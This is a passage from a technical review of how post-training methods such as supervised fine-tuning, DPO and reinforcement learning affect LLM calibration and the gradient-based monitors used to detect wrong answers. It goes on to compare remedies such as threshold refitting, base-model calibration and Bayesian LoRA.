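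The DPO gradient also contains a factor that the monitor's gradient lacks. This factor shrinks as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's grows relative to its value in the starting model, whatever the absolute probabilities. Suppose both answers start at 0.20, then the preferred one falls to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001. The model has learned the preference, but the own-answer factor for the preferred answer has risen from 0.80 to 0.90. DPO therefore doesn't necessarily shrink a monitor's readings, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

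### Confident errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. They used 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose entities range from famous to obscure in the case of PopQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

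| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

After tuning, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common, and the calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. If an operator had used the base Mistral model to set a threshold of 0.95, above which answers skipped review, one in 25 wrong answers would have skipped review before tuning and one in four afterward.

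These counts don't show that the ranking got worse, because confident right answers also became more common. The base Mistral model gave a probability above 0.95 to 20% of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones, compared with 45% and 11% for the tuned model. The gap between the two rates at this threshold widened from 20 to 34 points.

The effect sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The base LLaMA-3.1-8B has 38, 23 or 63 confident errors depending on the table, and the increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another. In the main results, tuning lowers Mistral's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in a breakdown by dataset, its accuracy rises on both datasets. Every version of the figures still shows a large increase in confident errors.

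#### Weights or chat template

Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. To separate the template's effect from that of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models questions without it. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base | Tuned, bare question | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
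| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper's introduction reports an increase of 4.1 to 6.0 times on bare questions, but the table gives 13.7 times for Mistral. The introduction also attributes the "vast majority" of the increase to the weights, but in the table, removing the template leaves only 51% of the extra errors for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA. The comparison is also confounded because the base models saw two example questions with answers and the tuned models saw none.

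The weights matter much more on multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. One explanation for the difference is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the template can do little to change the wording.

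They also found that models gave an answer a higher probability of being true, by 16 points on average, when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the user supplied it. A monitor that asks the model to judge its answer and takes the gradient of that judgement could therefore get smaller readings just because of where the answer appears.

#### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

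Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which show when confidence rises. Huang and colleagues counted 63 confident errors in the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Average answer length stayed between about 2.5 and 3.5 tokens, so length can't explain much of the increase.

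Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number, a larger proportional rise than either later stage produced. This is consistent with the link between prediction loss and calibration. A model can be calibrated on the text it was trained on but overconfident on other text, and Tülu's fine-tuning examples are a curated mix of responses that differ from the test questions.

Huang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Mistral further with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. The number of confident errors barely changed after one pass, from 1,615 to 1,630, but then rose to 2,409 after eight passes, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They prove that the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, and they propose limiting that margin. But the ordinary prediction loss on a single fixed label behaves the same way, so the proof doesn't explain why DPO should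 be worse than repeated supervised fine-tuning.

#### Whether confident errors remain detectable

In the paper, the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. The tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in most samples, so their wrong answers looked as consistent as their correct ones.

The 0.51 probably applies only to confident answers. It is far below the 0.70 to 0.82 that Hu and colleagues measured for an instruction-tuned LLaMA on three question sets. It is close to the results of another test in the paper, which used only answers with confidence above 0.95 and where agreement between repeated answers scored 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. The answer's probability scored 0.66 and 0.72 in that test, so even among very confident answers, right ones tended to have slightly higher probabilities than wrong ones. A last-layer gradient computed on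 the model's own answer ranks short answers in nearly the same order as their probability, so it should keep a similar amount of signal.

DPO weakened this remaining signal. Among confident answers, the AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The set of confident answers also changed, because DPO moved more answers above a probability of 0.95, but a deployed monitor would face the same change.

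The signal in the hidden states weakened less. Linear probes trained to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.81 near the last layer before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes. A monitor such as Grad Detect, which seems to rely mainly on the model's internal representation, might therefore survive preference training better than one that depends on confidence. Nobody has tested this, and none of the studies in this section computed a monitor's gradients.

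### Supervised, GRPO and DPO training on the same data

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because developers use different data at each stage. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the same model on the same questions in three ways. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics problems and two versions of TriviaQA, they used the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

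| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable only in comparison with supervised fine-tuning, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". Compared with the starting model, GRPO left the AUROC unchanged, and both methods lowered the calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and the models' inflated confidence.

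DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from the mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, it rose from 0.829 to 0.851. The result is weak evidence about DPO in general because the rejected answer for mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string, whereas developers normally pair two plausible answers.

Supervised fine-tuning had an advantage on these tasks too, since the training data included examples of the model's answers labelled as correct or incorrect, which trained the confidence score directly. But the AUROC also rose by 0.02 to 0.09 on all four classification tasks, where confidence was just the probability of a label.

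#### Readings near zero that still rank answers

Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. These are four of the groups for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

| Group | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.971 | 60% | 0.607 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 72% | 0.755 | 75% |
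| 5 | 1.000 | 94% | 0.933 | 95% |
| 10 (highest) | 1.000 | 99% | 0.990 | 99% |

After GRPO, average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, yet accuracy across those nine rose with confidence from 72% to 99%. Differences in confidence too small to show at three decimals still ranked the answers well. This is direct evidence against premise 5, because the own-answer gradient factors in these groups would be tiny but keep the same order.

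Such a ranking is fragile. In bfloat16 arithmetic, probabilities this close to 1 round to exactly 1, which makes the gradient on the label's logit zero. Nearly all the answers in the top nine groups would then tie, and the AUROC would fall from 0.82 to about 0.63. A threshold would also be hard to set. In a test on TriviaQA, the system looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning.

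Supervised fine-tuning therefore had the opposite effect of what the vanishing-gradient argument predicts. In the second group, the starting model was also at 1.000, and fine-tuning on the same tasks reduced this to 0.755. The own-answer factor grew from less than 0.001 to about 0.25. The questions were new but came from tasks the model had just trained on, which is the case premise 3 describes.

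### Reasoning models

For models that write out long chains of reasoning, researchers must also decide when to measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems. The first was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, and the second by GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. The confidence score rises as the model's next-token predictions become more concentrated.

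| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC before reasoning measures how well confidence in the first token predicts whether the model will solve the problem. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.320, which is worse than guessing, so it was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Reversing the confidence score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than for any other model in the table. Training reversed the signal instead of erasing it, but a monitor that still treated low confidence as a sign of failure would tend to flag problems the model could solve.

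The results were different after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among all of them, then among only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the reinforcement learning model's score by 5.4 points and lowered the scores of the other two trained models. More than half of that gain comes from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test also compares several attempts at one problem, whereas a deployed monitor has to compare answers to different questions.

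Plots of confidence over the course of a solution help explain these results. In the reinforcement learning model, correct and incorrect solutions had almost the same confidence at first, then separated once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, correct solutions had higher confidence at first, but incorrect ones had higher confidence later. In the supervised fine-tuned model, correct solutions had higher confidence for most of their length, which made its confidence the most useful for abandoning bad attempts early.

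A gradient monitor that averages the loss over a whole solution would mix informative parts with uninformative or misleading ones. This problem is separate from shrinking gradients, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix it. The evidence covers only one starting model and only mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for a clinical or legal model.

### Why supervised fine-tuning helped in some studies and hurt in others

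Supervised fine-tuning improved error detection in experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. But it quadrupled Tülu's confident errors and weakened the signal before reasoning in Li and colleagues' experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

The starting model is probably the most important difference. Tülu started from a base model, which already had few confident errors. Hu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues started from models whose confidence had already been inflated by post-training, which gave supervised fine-tuning something to correct. An operator can't easily find out how inflated a released model's confidence is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and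 found no calibration figures in any of them.

The training objective also matters. Xie and colleagues compared objectives using the same starting model and questions, and only supervised fine-tuning raised the AUROC by much. But minimising the prediction loss doesn't guarantee this improvement. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct answers it had written itself, whereas Li and colleagues trained on another model's reasoning. Copying solutions that a model couldn't have produced may teach it to sound certain about problems it can't solve.

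The studies also differ in answer format. Hu and colleagues used short answers, and Xie and colleagues read confidence from a label or a single "Yes" or "No", so the prediction loss acted almost directly on the confidence score. In a solution of several thousand tokens, most of the loss comes from wording and routine steps. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning broke calibration even in base models, which suggests that long answers harm calibration whatever the training method.

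The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Huang and colleagues counted errors above a fixed probability, while Hu and colleagues measured ranking. A model can get worse on the first measure while improving on the second.

A hospital's result would therefore depend on which model it tunes and how. If it fine-tunes a base model on its clinical questions, the gradients on the model's own answers will probably shrink. If it fine-tunes a released chat model on the same questions, those gradients may grow, and a threshold set before tuning would then send too many answers to doctors. If it then trains the model on doctors' preferences between answers, the gradients could shrink again, and wrong answers in a style doctors like could have some of the smallest gradients.

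## How to keep a gradient monitor informative after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can upset a monitor's scale, threshold or ranking. The first two are cheap to repair, but a damaged ranking is harder.

### Refitting the monitor on the tuned model

The simplest remedy is to treat the tuned model as a new one. The operator asks it domain questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, has someone mark the answers, and picks a new threshold. The marked answers must come from the tuned model, because tuning changes some answers. Training questions are unsuitable because the model may have memorised the answers and would make too few mistakes.

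The number of marked errors matters more than the number of marked answers. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong 10% of the time and the hospital wants to catch 90% of the errors. About 20 of every 200 marked answers will be wrong. If a threshold catches 18 of those 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 68% to 99%. With 2,000 marked answers and 180 of 200 errors caught, the interval narrows to 85% to 94%.

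Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number, can make calibration worse when there is too little data to fit that number. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on text classification. With 64 labelled examples, only 13 were left for fitting the temperature, and scaling made calibration worse for every method they tried. With 256 or more labelled examples, scaling brought their own method's loss to within 0.01 of the loss from a search on validation data.

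A fitted value may also fail outside the domain it came from. For this reason, Jin, Wang and colleagues call temperature scaling "inherently domain-dependent" in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). A hospital that tunes one model for cardiology and oncology may therefore need a separate threshold for each.

After fine-tuning, Grad Detect, which compares gradient directions, requires new reference gradients, a retrained classifier and a new threshold. Kamat and colleagues found over 97% of the useful signal in the last five layers, so an operator could save work by recomputing the references only there. The clearest evidence for refitting comes from Grünefeld and colleagues, whose gradient classifiers often did worse than chance when applied to another model. However, they compared different models rather than one model before and after tuning.

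Refitting the threshold can't restore a monitor's ranking of right and wrong answers if that ranking is lost during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues, who found the large rise in confident errors after post-training, tested a threshold on the entropy of the model's predictions. When set to keep at least 97% of the right answers, it removed only 16 of 324 confident errors by LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Entropy and the gradient computed on the model's own answer both fall as confidence rises, so a last-layer gradient monitor would probably do about as badly.

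### Using the base model as a reference

Labelling answers is expensive, but a developer who has fine-tuned a base model usually still has the original. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model to find a temperature for the tuned one without labels. The method was first called Dual-Align and later DiCal.

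The method works on multiple-choice questions and compares the base and tuned models layer by layer. When both choose the same option, their intermediate predictions are similar, but the tuned model is more confident. In these cases, the method favours a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's.

When the models disagree, matching their probabilities could make the tuned model doubt an answer it has good reason to give. In these cases, their predictions split sharply at one intermediate layer. The method instead matches how evenly the chosen option's logit is spread over the layers after the split. The size of the split determines how much weight each kind of matching gets.

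On MMLU, this reduced the calibration error of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, and that of Gemma-3-27B from 23.8% to 5.2%. Fitting the temperature with labels gave 1.5% for Llama and 5.2% for Gemma. An earlier method that used only the questions on which the models agreed gave 7.8% for Llama.

Fine-tuned models disagree with their base versions too often to ignore. In the models that *SupportCal* (2026) examines, the two versions chose different options on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% in MathQA. Adding these questions to the fit at full weight improved calibration until about half were included, then made it worse. When each question had its own weight, calibration kept improving until all were included.

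#### What a temperature does to gradients

With two options, a temperature can't change the order of the confidence scores, but it can change the order of the gradients. If the monitor divides the logits by a temperature τ before computing the own-answer loss, the gradient norm is

(1 − *p*_τ) × ‖*u*‖ / τ,

where *p*_τ is the answer's probability after the division and *u* is the gradient of the original logit margin. Here is a made-up example:

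| Answer | Original probability | ‖*u*‖ | Gradient norm, τ = 1 | Gradient norm, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Wrong | 0.999 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.091 |

The higher temperature narrows the gap in confidence, so the sensitivity of the margin affects the score more and the wrong answer gets the higher score. This would help only if wrong answers have more sensitive margins. Luo and colleagues measured calibration, so their results don't show whether they do.

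#### Recognising the domain from a probability ratio

The base model can also show whether an input belongs to the tuned domain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the score

*S*(*x*) = probability of *x* under the base model / probability of *x* under the tuned model.

A high ratio suggests that the text comes from outside the domain. The researchers tuned versions of Llama-2 and Mistral on newsgroup posts, then tried to distinguish such posts from three other kinds of text. The ratio's AUROC was at least 0.995 every time. Probability alone had an AUROC of only about 0.008 on one set of film-review sentences, probably because a short text has a higher total probability than a long one, whatever its subject.

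Questions are often too short for the ratio to work well, so Zhang and colleagues let the tuned model answer first and apply the ratio to the question and answer together. Answers to unfamiliar questions can be very odd. For example, a model tuned on mathematics calculated a percentage and answered "30" when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants.

The ratio detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, but the system could use it to choose between the domain threshold and the general one. This would solve the problem of using a single threshold for mixed questions.

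An operator could divide the tuned model's gradient norm by the base model's norm for the same answer, which should cancel some of the variation due to length and vocabulary. This is only an inference from the probability results, and the base model's norm would add its own noise.

### Logit gradients weighted by weight uncertainty

Laplace methods avoid the factor 1 − *p* by taking the gradient of the logits instead of the loss. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced a version for LoRA called Laplace-LoRA. It starts after ordinary fine-tuning and treats the trained adapter as the centre of a Gaussian distribution of plausible adapters. The covariance of that distribution is

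Σ = (*F* + λ*I*)⁻¹.

*F* is the Fisher information summed over the fine-tuning examples, which is large in directions that the data pins down. The constant λ, called the prior precision, limits how far the weights could plausibly vary where the data provides no information. *I* is the identity matrix. With two options, the delta method gives

variance of the logit margin ≈ *u*ᵀΣ*u*.

Grünefeld and colleagues' score has the same form but replaces Σ with a constant and uses the gradient of the probability. Unlike that gradient, *u* doesn't vanish when the output probability saturates.

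Weighting by Σ can separate answers that have the same confidence and gradient norm. Suppose λ is 1 and two answers each have a margin gradient of length 1. The first answer's gradient lies in a direction where *F* is 99, so its variance is 1/100. The second's lies in a direction where the training data contributed nothing to *F*, so its variance is 1.

The method draws many margins from the resulting distribution and averages their probabilities to get a corrected probability. A margin of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.99. If the margin's standard deviation is 0.1, the average stays at 0.99, but if it is 3, the average falls to about 0.91.

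#### How saturation can return

Each fine-tuning example contributes about *p*(1 − *p*)*uu*ᵀ to *F*, so *F* shrinks and Σ grows as the model saturates on the training data. For example, suppose 1,000 examples all depend on one weight, with *u* = 1 and λ = 1. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, *F* is 90 and the variance of the weight is 0.011. At 0.999, *F* is about 1 and the variance is 0.5.

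The closer fit therefore makes the weight look less certain. The same effect weakens the importance scores in elastic weight consolidation. When *F* reaches zero, the score becomes ‖*u*‖²/λ, which is just the squared logit gradient divided by a constant. It no longer includes information about what the model learned from the domain data.

#### Results on fine-tuned models

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B after tuning the model on small question sets. They set λ using only the training data. The table shows the calibration error, in percent, for five of these sets after 5,000 training steps.

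| Question set | Ordinary LoRA | Laplace, output layer only | Laplace, all adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The full method did far better than the output-layer version here. But when Yang and colleagues set λ on separate validation data, the output-layer version did nearly as well, so part of the gap came from the choice of λ. Temperature scaling was also competitive in that test, though the full method had a lower calibration error on five of six question sets.

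The correction was smaller on unfamiliar subjects. For the model tuned on OpenBookQA, the calibration error on law questions fell from 35.2% to 24.7%, so the model remained badly overconfident.

This is the most direct evidence that logit gradients remain useful after fine-tuning on the same domain. It concerns calibration rather than ranking, however.

#### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Laplace-LoRA needs a lot of memory and, as *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, has to run a backward pass for each new question. That paper's alternative, ScalaBL, learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning and samples adapters at inference. It doesn't need that backward pass, so it is not a gradient monitor.

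*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) keeps the Laplace approach but applies it to fewer parameters. It freezes two projection matrices and trains only a small square matrix between them. For a rank-8 adapter, the simplest version stores 64 variances per weight matrix, whereas an ordinary rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,500 weights.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares its method with Laplace-LoRA on models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. Its method had lower calibration error on health, computer science and law (16.5% on law, compared with 23.9% for Laplace-LoRA), but higher error on engineering and on the three datasets closest to the training data.

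Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate λ, which reflects how large a change to the weights is plausible, from gradients before fine-tuning starts. If the pretrained model makes similar errors on examples whose gradients point the same way, one change to the weights would correct them all, so larger changes are plausible. With this λ, a score for weight uncertainty detected text from another task with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The usual method of setting λ from training data did much worse when there were few examples.

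*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, is less favourable to Laplace methods. It tested nine ways of fine-tuning or correcting Qwen3 models, with four random seeds each. Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent across datasets and used far more memory than the rest. On WinoGrande, the advantage of all the Bayesian methods faded as the training set grew, so a hospital with a large archive might gain little from them.

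Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to medical images and looked at the models' wrong answers. Ordinary LoRA models stayed confident in these errors, whereas Laplace-LoRA and several other Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did well. The researchers reported uncertainty only for wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how well any method separates right answers from wrong ones.

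### Direction and response to perturbation

Grad Detect doesn't use the gradient's length, so rescaling the gradient doesn't affect it. Embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity could get the same protection by dropping the gradient norm and keeping only the cosine term, 1 − cos(*g*, *g*′), where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients for the clean and noisy questions.

The cosine doesn't measure changes in length, though. Suppose noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.99 but leaves *u* unchanged. The gradient becomes ten times as long and keeps its direction, so 1 minus the cosine is 0, while the relative change, ‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖, is 9. A monitor could use this ratio to find answers whose confidence drops sharply under a small disturbance, even if their gradients are tiny. Dividing by a tiny norm amplifies rounding errors, so the calculation needs at least 32-bit arithmetic.

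Neither score should completely replace confidence, which is often the strongest signal. It is safer to feed both into a small classifier and refit it after tuning. Researchers have tested gradient directions and perturbations on released models. For fine-tuned models, the closest evidence is that Ranjan and colleagues could tell seen pairs from unseen ones, which is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones.

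### Changing the training

Developers who control the training can try to keep the model from becoming overconfident in the first place. Huang and colleagues do this for DPO by capping the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Their loss on a pair is

−ln σ(min(βΔ, *M*)), with *M* = 3.8 × exp(−*H* / ln *V*).

Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. σ turns a margin into a probability, as in the film-review example, and β is the usual DPO constant. *H* is the entropy of the starting model's prediction, and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary.

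Once βΔ exceeds *M*, the loss stops changing and the pair has no further effect on training. If the starting model was certain, *M* is 3.8 and the pair stops affecting training at an implied preference probability of 98%. If the starting model was completely uncertain, *M* is 1.4 and this happens at 80%. The cap is therefore lowest on questions where the starting model was least certain.

The table compares ordinary and capped DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which made 1,615 confident errors before this training.

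| Passes over the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight passes, many more than most developers use with DPO. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The cap also prevented the loss of accuracy that ordinary DPO caused. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO didn't inflate the margins.

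Capping mostly prevents further damage. Even the best result in the table leaves about 15 times as many confident errors as the base Mistral model made. For a gradient monitor, the cap should make gradients on the model's own answers shrink less. It would improve the ranking only if it restrained wrong answers more than right ones, which the entropy term may do. Huang and colleagues report that capping makes errors easier for detectors to separate, but this isn't evidence about gradients.

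#### Training on varied wordings

Diversity-oriented fine-tuning directly targets the ranking. Li and colleagues, who proposed it, found that for about 12% of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers on SQuAD, all ten sampled replies were identical, so semantic entropy missed these errors. They first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on several wordings of each correct answer, then use DPO to train it to prefer a list of varied wordings over a list of repetitive ones.

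Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC after both stages than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 0.025 on average. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.732 before tuning, 0.803 after ordinary tuning and 0.839 after both stages. The supervised stage alone did worse than ordinary tuning in two of the nine cases.

This training could harm a gradient monitor. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five wordings of a right answer, each with a different first word, then whichever it picks has a probability of 0.2 and an own-answer gradient factor of 0.8. A wrong answer that the model always words the same way, with a probability of 0.9, has a factor of only 0.1. Semantic entropy would give the right answer the lower risk score because it groups the five wordings by meaning, but the gradient monitor would give the right answer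 the higher score.

#### Gentler fine-tuning

Other methods are meant to limit overconfidence during supervised training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) adapts the learning rate to the loss and measures the effect on TruthfulQA with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the correctness of its answers. In one setting, the score worsened by 14.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 9.1 points with the adaptive method.

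Jin and colleagues add a second objective that rewards less concentrated predictions, while the usual prediction loss preserves accuracy. They report good calibration, especially outside the training domain. Less concentrated predictions should enlarge the gradients computed on the model's own answers, but this could make the gradients less useful for ranking answers if right and wrong answers are affected equally. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning, a round of ordinary supervised training may be enough, as it was in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

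### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it could repair | Evidence with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold or reference gradients | Threshold | Indirect, from moving classifiers between models |
| Temperature from the base model | Scale, possibly ranking | Inferred from calibration results |
| Probability ratio with the base model | Threshold for mixed questions | Inferred from detecting unfamiliar text |
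| Weighted logit gradients | Scale, possibly ranking | Direct on fine-tuned models, but not for ranking errors |
| Gradient direction or relative response | Scale | Direct for some direction scores, on released models |
| Capped DPO | Scale, possibly ranking | Inferred from counts of confident errors |
| Varied wordings | Ranking by semantic entropy | Inferred, and could be harmful |

Refitting the threshold comes first because every other remedy also changes the readings and so needs a new threshold. If errors still rank below right answers after that, logit gradients and gradient direction are the best candidates to try next, since they can use information that confidence doesn't contain. Changing the training makes sense mainly for developers who already planned to retrain.

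### A before-and-after test

An operator can find out what fine-tuning did to a monitor by running the same questions through the model before and after tuning. The questions need to include some from the fine-tuning data, some new ones from the same domain, and some from outside it. The new questions from the same domain should include facts the base model already knew, because a model can forget these when it learns similar new ones.

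1. Give the base model a few example answers in its prompt, so that its answers are about as long as the tuned model's.
2. For every answer from both models, record whether it is right, its probability and its gradient score, all in 32-bit arithmetic.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the gradient score and of plain confidence separately for each group. Pooling the groups could hide a failure inside the domain.
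4. Split the new domain questions in half. Set a threshold on the base model with the first half and apply it unchanged to the tuned model on the second half.
5. Refit the threshold using the tuned model's answers to the first half, then apply it to the second half again.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and test several checkpoints from each run, including some from after the loss on held-out data has stopped falling.

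If the frozen threshold misses many errors and the refitted one catches them without flagging many more correct answers, the only problem was the threshold. Late checkpoints matter because memorisation grows as training continues, and a monitor that works after one pass may fail after ten. Answers that changed during tuning are worth counting separately, since a good overall AUROC can hide failures among them.

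#### Comparing answers with the same confidence

The test also has to show whether gradients add anything to confidence. To do this, the operator sorts the answers into narrow bands of confidence and calculates the gradient score's AUROC within each band. This example has ten answers:

| Confidence | Scores of wrong answers | Scores of right answers | AUROC within the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.60 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.38, 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
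| About 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.5 |

Over all ten answers, the wrong answer has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Confidence alone would give the same AUROC if the answers in each band were tied, and within each band the gradient score does no better than guessing. If the wrong answer in the second band had scored 0.08 instead of 0.05, the AUROC in that band would be 1, and the gradient score would have flagged a confident error that confidence alone does not.

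The bands must be narrow in 1 − *p*, not just in *p*. Between *p* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.9999, 1 − *p* varies a hundredfold, so differences in confidence could still account for all of the ranking within that band. As a check, the AUROC of confidence alone should be close to 0.5 in every band.

Each narrow band also needs many errors for a precise AUROC estimate. In a band with 20 wrong and 180 right answers, a useless score would typically have an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63. With 100 wrong and 900 right, the range is 0.44 to 0.56. Averaging the AUROCs over bands, weighted by the number of wrong-right pairs in each, makes better use of a small sample.

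The within-band figure matters more after fine-tuning because most answers can end up in the same confidence band. If all ten answers in the example had a confidence of about 0.95 after fine-tuning, and the gradient score still added no information beyond confidence, its overall AUROC would fall from 0.80 to about 0.5.
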